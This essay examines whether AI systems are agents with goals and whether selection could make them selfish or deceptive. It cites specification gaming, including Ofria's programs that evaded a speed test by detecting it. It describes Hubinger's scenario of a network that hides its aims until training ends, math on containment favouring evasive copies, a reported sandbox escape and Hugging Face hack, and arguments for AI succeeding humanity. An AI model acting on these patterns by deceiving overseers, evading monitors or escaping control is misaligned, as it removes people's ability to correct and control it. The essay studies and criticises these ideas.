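In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger denies that any present program is an agent. He starts from the fact that organisms manufacture themselves. A cell constantly rebuilds the membrane and enzymes that keep it alive, and it dies if it stops. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, and Jaeger thinks this lets living things set their own goals. An algorithm gets its goal and its surroundings from someone else, and it can stop running for a year without harm.

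This is a good explanation of how goals first appeared on Earth. It also captures a real difference between organisms and the programs in Tierra and Avida, which copy themselves but never have to build or repair the processors that run them. But Ray gave Tierra's programs no fitness function, so they had no goal imposed from outside. And even if goals began with self-maintenance, that doesn't mean every later goal requires it. A person who dies to save a stranger acts on a purpose of her own, even though it does nothing to keep her alive.

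The robot Cog, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building in the 1990s, lies between the two. The team planned to give it simple built-in preferences, along with heat sensors and alarms so that it would learn to protect its motors. Dennett, a member of the team, argued that our reasons for saying that something matters to such a robot would parallel those we give for animals. Sceptics would then have to explain why the robot's preferences don't count. Jaeger could correctly answer that Cog didn't make the parts it protects, but he would still need to show why having a goal requires making them.

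Dennett also expected Cog's makers to lose some of their authority over what it was doing. If they programmed it to say "it's green" in a certain internal state, it might, after a period of learning, say so in a slightly different state. Asked whether the words would then mean something else, he answered "Maybe." Any change in meaning would come from the robot's own experience, whereas the coin detector acquired a new meaning when its owners chose a new job for it.

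### Reinforcement learners as minimal agents

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that some existing programs are agents in a minimal sense. A program that learns by reinforcement produces outputs that affect what it encounters next, and it has learned to produce them because of their results. A network trained only to label photographs has neither feature, since its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture it receives next, and training corrects each answer separately.

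Butlin adds that a program with a model of its surroundings may act for reasons. When AlphaZero looks ahead, it picks a move because of where the move is likely to lead. It can also reach the same end by different means, changing its plan whenever the opponent blocks it, whereas a thermostat has only one response to cold.

A trained system's goals can be its own even if engineers chose the reward. Natural selection made sugar taste good to us, and we don't say that a child who reaches for a sweet is pursuing someone else's goal. A better objection to calling such a system an agent is that a minimal agent may have very simple internal workings. A program that learns to go left in a two-armed maze might meet Butlin's conditions, but calling it an agent tells us hardly anything about what it would do elsewhere. Agency is more informative when treated as a matter of degree, depending on how many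 situations a goal covers and how many ways the system has of reaching it.

### Language models

A language model's initial training is closer to labelling photographs than to playing chess, because the model's predictions have no effect on the text it sees next. Later reinforcement learning rewards whole answers, and when the model runs in a scaffold, its actions affect what it reads next. By Butlin's criteria, the case for minimal agency is much stronger for a model trained and used this way than for one that has only learned to continue text.

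Its internal states can also play the causal role that Dretske required. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model activated a representation of "rabbit" before it began the next line, which it ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word therefore helped to determine the words before it. This is good evidence of a goal, though the goal lasted for one line of verse and came from a request for a rhyme.

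The same research gives a reason not to rely on what a model says about itself. Dennett had predicted that if Cog ever learned to converse well, its own statements would rival its monitors as a source of knowledge about what it was doing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. It had learned to give explanations from human writing, and these need not match its own workings. In later experiments, Lindsey inserted the representation of a concept into a model's internal states and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time, so its reports have some connection to its states.

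Other researchers have looked for lasting preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single scale of values could account for the answers. They gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

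where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. The answers of larger models fitted such a scale better and contained fewer circles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The intentional stance would lead us to look for consistent answers, but these came from questionnaires, and a model can answer consistently about which outcomes it prefers without doing anything to bring them about. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural values models express change a great deal with the format of the question, and a preference that disappears when someone rewords the question explains little of what the model will do.

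Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour more directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They first measured how well each model could do the parts of a task, such as estimating the height of a block, and then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Most models fell short of this figure, so they were not fully applying their abilities to the goal they had been given. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only moderately.

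That experiment measured how hard a model works towards somebody else's goal. A goal would be the model's own, in the sense that applies to the sleeper's robot, only if it also persisted when the user's instructions changed and the model found new means when the old ones failed. A language model can play a ruthless trader in one conversation and a patient teacher in the next, and most of its goals in either role come from the prompt. Better candidates are tendencies built into the weights by training that show up in both roles, such as a habit of agreeing with the user. Developers rarely intend this habit, but training can produce it whenever the people who rate the answers prefer agreement.

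## What evolved agents would pursue

Developers train a language model to give good answers, but the model may learn to agree with people instead. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who had many descendants, yet hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People want food, sex, friends, status and a good life for the children they have. For most of human history, people who pursued these things also tended to leave more descendants, so a separate desire for descendants would have made little difference.

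*Instrumental succession*, published in 2026, calls reproduction the "terminal goal" of humans and says the goals brains pursue are intermediate ones that serve it. This fairly summarizes what selection favoured, but not what people want. If men wanted as many descendants as possible, sperm banks would have far more volunteers than they could use, since a donor can have dozens of children with little effort.

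### Selection targets and acquired goals

Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew the same distinction for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the process that adjusts a network, such as gradient descent, the base optimizer. The trained network may itself search for actions that serve a goal, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. In these terms, natural selection is a base optimizer and human beings are mesa-optimizers. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training score that matches what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the network's own goal to match that score.

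A network can earn a perfect score and still have the wrong goal. Suppose it learns to escape from 1,000 mazes, all with green exits. A network that looks for exits and one that looks for green things get the same score, so training can't favour either. If ten of the mazes have a red exit and a green object elsewhere, the network that looks for green things fails those ten and scores 1 per cent less, so training disfavours the wrong goal, but only weakly.

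Lauro Langosco and colleagues observed such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a network that understands its own training. If it had a goal that reached beyond the current task and expected training to change that goal, it could behave as its trainers wanted until training ended. It would pass more tests of the same kind, so they would not expose it.

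### Does the human case carry over to trained networks?

The AI researcher Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution is a bad guide to AI. He mainly disputes the hypothesis that the abilities of AI systems will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities once did, but his reasoning also applies to their goals. He points out that each generation of animals takes many billions of learning steps in total, and that what the animals learned is lost when they die. Differences in reproductive success slightly change the mix of inherited traits, and the next generation starts learning again.

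Evolution can't adjust an adult's desires directly, because it changes genes, which build a brain and some of its rewards, and the brain learns the rest. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour, and the changes stay. Pope adds in a separate comment that an optimizer with access to a system's inner workings controls it better than one without, even if the person using it doesn't know how the system works. His picture of evolution is a little too simple, because besides passing on genes, many animals teach their young or leave them a changed environment, such as a beaver dam.

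Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary car maker, EVO-Inc, that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers could learn nothing about their own cars from its accidents, because their cars have no landmines. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz counters that it would matter if EVO-Inc still dominated the market and built the most functional cars.

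Pope is right that one species, produced by a very different process, can't show how far a trained network's goal will stray from its score. But the CoinRun agent learned by gradient descent and still pursued the wrong goal, so the evidence for such a gap doesn't depend on the analogy with humans. Once people notice the gap, gradient descent makes it easier to close, for instance by training the agent on some levels where the coin is elsewhere.

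### Programs that satisfied the letter of the rule

A badly chosen score causes trouble even if the program has no goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose programs surprised them.

One evolutionary system tried to repair a faulty program for sorting lists. The tests checked only whether the items in the output were in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. In another experiment with this system, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because the scorer had nothing to compare, it gave every candidate full marks.

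Robert Feldt evolved control programs for a system that brakes landing aircraft and scored them on how low they kept the forces. Some candidates applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero. These candidates got perfect scores, although the force would have destroyed any real aircraft.

For one experiment, Charles Ofria, a co-creator of Avida, wanted to stop his self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The programs in the main population eventually sped up anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test random inputs like those in the main population. After that,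 the programs performed the calculations that sped up their copying only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

Researchers contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. It does show that they require very little intelligence. Ofria's programs couldn't understand that they were being tested. His test removed the variants it could detect, and the others multiplied.

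### Would selection make AI selfish?

None of these programs represented its own survival as an aim, but there are two arguments that more capable systems would protect themselves. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent has to keep existing to achieve almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." This argument applies to an agent that has a lasting goal and knows that people could switch it off, whether or not the agent evolved. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

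In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that competition weakens safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

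He uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because this makes the mothers readier to mate again. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would not last long.

Hendrycks tells a speculative story about how this could happen with AI. Companies give their agents goals and constraints. Some tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs only not to get caught. Agents with the weaker constraint have more options, so they generally earn more. After the agents go months without a visible mistake, companies drop human checks to save money, and those that refuse fall behind. Rivals copy the most successful agents. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and a generation might take minutes.

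How far rule-breaking spreads depends on how often people catch it. Suppose that agents willing to break rules gain 2 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. If they start at 1 per cent of the population, they would make up half of it after about 232 generations. But they would become rarer if users found and withdrew more than about 2 per cent of them each generation. With a 10 per cent advantage, they would reach half in only about 48 generations, and users would have to withdraw more than about 9 per cent of them each generation to make them rarer. The argument is therefore strongest where breaking rules brings a large advantage and is hard to detect.

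Hendrycks's broad use of "selfish" is also a problem. He says that an AI often behaves selfishly, without any intent, when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. Software has been selfish in that sense for decades. But he also concludes that selfish agents would have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which doesn't follow from a product selling well.

### Domesticated evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes what he means by "natural selection" during his argument. He argues that selection acts on AI by using conditions that dog breeding also meets, then argues that selection produces selfishness by relying on wild animals, where no one chooses which ones survive and mate.

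To make the difference precise, they use what Godfrey-Smith calls Darwinian spaces. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, and its place in the space depends on several features. One is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Another is whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness. A third is whether success comes from an individual's own traits or from luck. Boudry and Friederich add features on which AI differs from wild organisms:

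| | Typical Darwinian evolution | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Small, undirected mutations | Changes that engineers choose, some of them very large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier models, including competitors' |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Tests, customers and company decisions |

The last row matters most, because the more foresight guides the process, the less Darwinian it is and the less we can infer from what wild evolution produces. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 are fully domesticated, because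 people control how each new model is made.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders made some dogs vicious on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI. Boudry and Friederich therefore predict only that domesticated AI will turn out as its breeders wish. Even that may not hold, because breeding produces the traits that breeders reward, and these may differ from the traits they want.

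An intelligent AI might also work out what its breeders are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. This correctly answers Hendrycks, but in Hubinger's scenario the unwanted goal comes from training and doesn't have to be selfish at the start. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they involve no gradual selection for selfishness, though they admit that the distinction would be little comfort to the victims.

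They also doubt that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators set standards, and courts award damages. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, the settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources per unit of electricity.

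They note that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and that its developers understand its workings much less well. They answer that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, although some of their potato varieties were poisonous. The comparison with aviation is also weakened because a plane crash is public and happens to the airline's own customers. If an AI agent quietly harms other people while earning money for its owner, the market has no similar way of punishing it.

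Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if the systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete without human supervision. Even then, the two expect very intelligent systems to plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But those plans would depend on the systems' goals, and systems that had escaped human control might have bad ones.

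### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond to what the philosophers Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral. Müller and colleagues warn that in open environments, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

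The researchers think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk or the colour of fur, which don't affect whether they can control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans stay in control. The release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that a system doesn't have to be intelligent to manipulate its victims. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. The researchers also expect that any efficient self-copying system will eventually divert resources people need, because AI and humans use the same ones.

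Their other main warning is that imperfect containment favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a measure eliminates 99 per cent of ordinary copies of a program in each round, but only half of those with an inherited ability to evade it. Each round then multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by 50. If one copy in a million is evasive at the start, evasive copies make up 86 per cent of the survivors after four rounds.

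Containment can still work. If there are only 10,000 copies, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is evasive, and the same measure would probably wipe them all out in a few rounds unless an evasive variant arose first. The warning applies mainly to large populations that keep producing heritable variants, which is a good reason to act while a population is still small. The team wants humans to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

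Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still set every benchmark. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but it selects which agents will have descendants mainly by how well they solve programming problems that its designers picked, and none of the agents reproduces on its own. Boudry also denies that greater ability makes a system harder to control, because chess programs have far surpassed the best grandmasters without resisting human control. The chess example proves little, because a chess program can only choose moves, however good it gets, while a more capable general agent can do more things.

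Boudry published a shorter version of his reply as a commentary in PNAS. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control. They argued that as AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, or phenotype, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Testing can indeed miss such failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. If people used that system ten million times a day, it would fail this way about a hundred times each day.

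Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance alone. But a dog with a rare fault could harm only the people near it, whereas millions of people may use copies of an AI model that all share the same fault.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think an AI that deceives people gains influence over them, which could help it acquire further abilities, including copying itself with heritable variation. Boudry says deception in biology means giving false information that helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but its genes spread if the trick works. He sees no such benefit for a language model, because its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He thinks a model that deceives is only reproducing human patterns, as it would if it professed love in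 a romantic story.

This explains why much deceptive output from language models isn't an evolved survival strategy. Boudry accepts that the output can still do harm, but his claim that a model's propagation never depends on deception goes too far. If testers choose between several versions of a model and prefer the one that hides its mistakes best, they select for deception. Boudry can fairly answer that companies also retrain models when they notice them deceiving people, but retraining corrects only the deception they notice, which was also the weakness of Ofria's test.

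The two sides also disagree about caution. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can itself do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He still accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may call for a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, so there is little disagreement over that policy.

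Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose to assess five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether memories, instructions, tools or code persist from one version to the next
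- whether it has ways of changing them
- whether rewards, markets or the need to avoid detection favour some versions over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through web browsers or cloud computing

Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep records of each version's ancestry, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Developers would also have to follow fixed limits, including a ban on agents that obtain cloud computing on their own. They say the question should shift from how capable a model is to "Can this system become a lineage?" Their list of properties is useful because a system could score high on four of them and still be unable to evolve without people. They don't say how much of each property is too much, which would be the hardest part of writing such a rule.

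### How near is an ecosystem scenario?

Everyone in this exchange agrees that blind evolution of capable AI would be dangerous, but they disagree, mainly about how close it is. Müller and colleagues' original article asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry finds the comparison overblown, because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled the selection of AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that the routes to a new animal-borne disease were known in advance and stricter rules could have limited them.

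AI agents have copied themselves in tests, sometimes without explicit instructions to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but argue that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Nobody in the exchange describes a test that led to copies making further copies, passing on differences and spreading because of those differences.

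A program that can copy itself won't necessarily start a lineage that evolves. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched 3 billion random sequences of Avida instructions and found 170 that could copy themselves. They used these to start new populations instead of the usual handwritten ancestor. Some of the 170 could not evolve, but this is only partly reassuring, because most did evolve in a world that supplied mutations and room to multiply.

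A language model might not have to wait for mutations to gain new functions. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can acquire resistance by taking up genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved. Müller and colleagues suggest that an AI could similarly predict which functions it needs to survive and copy itself, and then find code for them. Such evolution would be less Darwinian by Boudry and Friederich's standard because it would depend more on foresight, but it would still be about as dangerous.

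A reader's comment on Boudry's essay shows how easily people can confuse training with evolution. The reader describes a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face without human help. The reader sees this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed, but adds that such a system doesn't need malice and only has to be very good at optimising.

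If this account is right, the incident is evidence against Boudry's description of AI systems as passive things that wait for input. But explaining it doesn't require generations of competing descendants, since training alone can produce an agent that pursues its task by harmful means. Trained agents may therefore do serious damage long before an ecosystem scenario begins.

### Open-weight models and computer viruses

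Anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Müller and colleagues argue that this situation looks more like ecology than animal husbandry, because copying is easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors decide which versions spread. A company may breed its model to be docile, but others may later select versions that hold people's attention or evade filters.

Boudry answers that breeding does not need a central programme. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless separate decisions, often unconscious. Because breeders wanted different things, dogs developed in many directions instead of into a single dangerous type. He adds that if criminals select a model for its skill at attacking computers, the harm comes from their intentions, not from blind evolution.

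The family trees on Hugging Face, where developers seem to change their copies in the same direction, fit his description fairly well. But unconscious selection can also produce traits that no breeder wanted. Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, came to look like young rice because farmers pulled up the plants they could recognise. Despite their foresight, they bred a weed that was harder to find. Filters and safety tests could affect open-weight models in a similar way, if people keep copying whichever versions happen to pass. So the number of breeders matters less than whether they can see the trait they are selecting.

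Computer viruses are the opposite case, since they copy themselves without asking anyone but mostly lack heritable variation. Boudry and Friederich therefore list most of them as marginal cases of evolution. The table compares them with other systems:

| | Copies itself without a person's decision | Copies inherit differences | What decides which versions spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's programs | Yes, inside a simulation | Yes | Competition for memory and processor time |
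| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | Yes | Mainly benchmarks that people chose |
| Open-weight models | No | Yes | The choices of many developers and users |
| Most computer viruses | Yes | No | Weak defences, and people who write new versions |
| AI agents that copied themselves in tests | Yes | Not shown | Nothing so far |

Of these systems, only Tierra's programs combine independent copying with inherited differences, and they run in a closed simulation. On present evidence, Boudry is therefore right that AI isn't evolving in the wild. It's hard to predict how long this will last, because self-copying and self-modification already exist in separate systems, and combining them doesn't obviously require a scientific breakthrough. Somebody could do it carelessly or on purpose. Large models need expensive hardware, whose owner would probably notice an unauthorized copy, but this protection weakens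 as smaller models improve.

Boudry expects feral AI to lead to an arms race like the one over computer viruses, which neither side has won. A commenter on his essay calls viruses and worms a natural experiment in self-propagating software, noting that they have circulated since the 1980s without bringing down the internet. But that experiment mostly tested copying, because viruses usually depended on human programmers for useful new features. Defenders had time to respond while the programmers worked. An AI agent that could improve its own copies would leave defenders less time.

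He also takes comfort in the fact that parasites in nature rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But the exceptions can be severe. Ben Scheele and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that a fungal disease, which people had helped spread around the world, had contributed to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species. Those amphibians had no earlier experience of the fungus, just as people defending computers have none with software that evolves on its own. Unlike the amphibians, these defenders can study the threat beforehand and use other AI systems against it, as Boudry recommends.

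## What it would mean for machines to succeed us

People who call AI our successor usually claim that machines will exceed us, descend from us, and replace us, but each of these claims can be true without the others.

AlphaZero plays chess better than any human. But it learned without any human games, so its skill hardly descends from ours, and people still play chess. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a contagious tumour that started in the cells of one dog and now spreads from dog to dog as a lineage of its own. The tumour descends from dogs but has not surpassed or replaced them, and it would die out without them. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) mentions grey squirrels, which came from North America and have replaced red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom without descending from them. The greys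 also carry a virus that kills red squirrels, so their success doesn't show that they are the more capable animal.

### Butler and Moravec

In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler expected people to survive being replaced by machines. He wrote that we would become to machines what horses and dogs are to us, and would probably be better off. He thought machines would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build their young. But he saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which people were keen to bring about. He described machines as descended from other machines, watches from clocks and all machinery from the lever, rather than from the people who choose which kinds multiply.

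Butler also expected machines to surpass us morally, since they would feel no jealousy, greed or regret. But lacking these feelings isn't enough to make a machine moral, since a pocket calculator lacks them too. He then demanded the immediate destruction of every machine, adding that if this was impossible, our slavery had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, with remarks on courtship between steam engines, but Butler called the eventual supremacy of machines certain and refused to welcome it.

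Hans Moravec, who had argued from biological evolution that intelligent machines were possible, welcomed the prospect of their succeeding us. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that we could take pride in such machines when they called themselves our descendants. He meant descent through culture, which already passes on much of what people know and can do. He compared this to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began as clay crystals that copied themselves and came to use organic molecules, which eventually took over heredity. Machines that carried our culture might take over from DNA in the same way. The clay theory is unproven, so it illustrates such a takeover but is not evidence that one has happened.

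### Sutton's case for accepting succession

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, gave a four-step argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
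3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed us, though this could go well or badly. He sees the succession as a new stage of the universe. Living things replicate without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and change what they make. He says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring.

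Patel accepts all four steps but does not find them reassuring. He thinks kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too. He adds that Russians unhappy with the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change was coming before supporting it. He would give AI good values, as parents try to do with children, even if nobody can agree on a complete morality. Sutton doubts that there are universal values but agrees that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his first step, because if nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent for it either. A change that happens regardless is also not voluntary for those who object.

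In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) again calls AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. He opposes centralised control based on fear. In May he described the kind of agent he wants to build. It would start with no knowledge of the world and learn everything from experience, and its core might fit into five pages of code (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

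This plan weakens two parts of his case. An agent of this kind would inherit much less from us than language models, which are trained on human writing and which Sutton considers a dead end for superintelligence. His successors would therefore be our offspring in a weaker sense. And the five pages would explain how the agent learns, but not what it has learned or come to want, so its designers might understand its mind little better than parents understand a child's.

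### The argument for welcoming successors

Sutton mainly argues that succession will happen. The argument that we should welcome it needs three premises:

- Value lies in minds and their achievements, not in biology.
- Machines could carry these achievements further than we can.
- Resisting would be futile or wrong.

Moravec and Sutton come close to holding all three. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode of his podcast with Sutton as guest, Daniel Faggella asks how we should define and create a "worthy successor". According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella believes we have a moral duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe this but now disagrees.

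A critic can accept that a machine's mind would matter and still deny that one mind can make up for the loss of another. If someone painlessly killed a happy person and created an equally happy one, total happiness would be the same, but the killer would have wronged the victim. People alive now have claims of their own, including a claim to a say in their future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects on this ground even to rule by a benevolent AI. She reports that an employee of a large AI company expected humanity to lose power permanently, but thought this much better than everyone dying, which he feared most. Butler's well-kept horses also have no say, however kindly they are treated.

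Machines more capable than us would not necessarily carry our achievements further, since a system can be extremely good at pursuing something worthless. They might also have no conscious experience. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a civilisation full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. This outcome is a serious possibility if John Searle is right that running a program is never enough for understanding, and much less likely on Daniel Dennett's view. There is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. Someone who thinks the machines have an even chance of being conscious should expect only half the value their future appears to have, even before considering what we owe to people alive now.

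The best argument that it is **futile to resist** being succeeded by machines is competition. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate and invest better than people. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them. If every company does the same, people lose their leading role in the economy without anyone having decided that they should. The essay presents this as a future that many in the technology industry silently expect, and its author does not call it positive.

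This pressure is real, but it doesn't make the outcome certain. Countries have refrained from cloning people even though no world government could stop them, although cloning offers far less profit or military advantage than AI. Intelligence alone is also not enough for Sutton's fourth step, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. The step is more convincing for a very large gap in general ability, like the one between humans and other apes, and for machines that act on goals of their own.

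Even if machines were certain to succeed us, that certainty would not make the outcome good. Death is certain too, but medicine is still worthwhile. The biologist T. H. Huxley argued in 1893 that moral progress depends on fighting the process of evolution, not on imitating it. The dispute over "handoverism", the plan to let AIs take charge, shows that people can agree about a trend but disagree about how to respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the AI researcher Jan Leike disavows such a handover and that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Mowshowitz thinks the only acceptable alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

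Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's description of people who believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. If machines with feelings exist one day, we will probably owe them decent treatment. But that wouldn't oblige us to create them or make way for them, just as owing children care doesn't oblige anyone to have children or to give up their home to them. Morally superior machines might also choose not to displace anyone.

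### Merging instead of being replaced

Some people hope to avoid the choice by joining the machines. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2017 that humanity could either start digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out what a successful "merge" would look like. The most extreme kind of merge would be uploading a brain to a computer. Torres points out that many people who want posthumans to take over reject succession by AI, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

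A copy of a brain could exist alongside the original, which makes it doubtful that the copy is the same person. In *Mind Children*, Moravec tried to avoid this problem by imagining a gradual operation. A robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain, lets the patient check that the simulation feels no different, removes the layer and goes on to the next. Philosophers still dispute whether the patient survives. The Nation also raises the practical question of who would own the computers that uploaded people run on.

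### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Biologists have a stricter idea of merger, based on reproduction. A major transition in individuality occurs when things that used to reproduce independently become parts of a new individual that reproduces, and undergoes natural selection, as a whole. Cells became animals this way, and solitary insects became colonies. Not every big change in evolution qualifies. The original list of major transitions, from 1995, included the origin of human language, but *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that critics objected because language did not join free-living individuals into a larger one.

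The complex cell, from which all animals and plants are made, is the model for a merger between unlike partners. It arose when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism from another branch of life. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They lost most of their genes, and the cell now passes its mitochondria on when it divides, so neither partner leaves descendants without the other.

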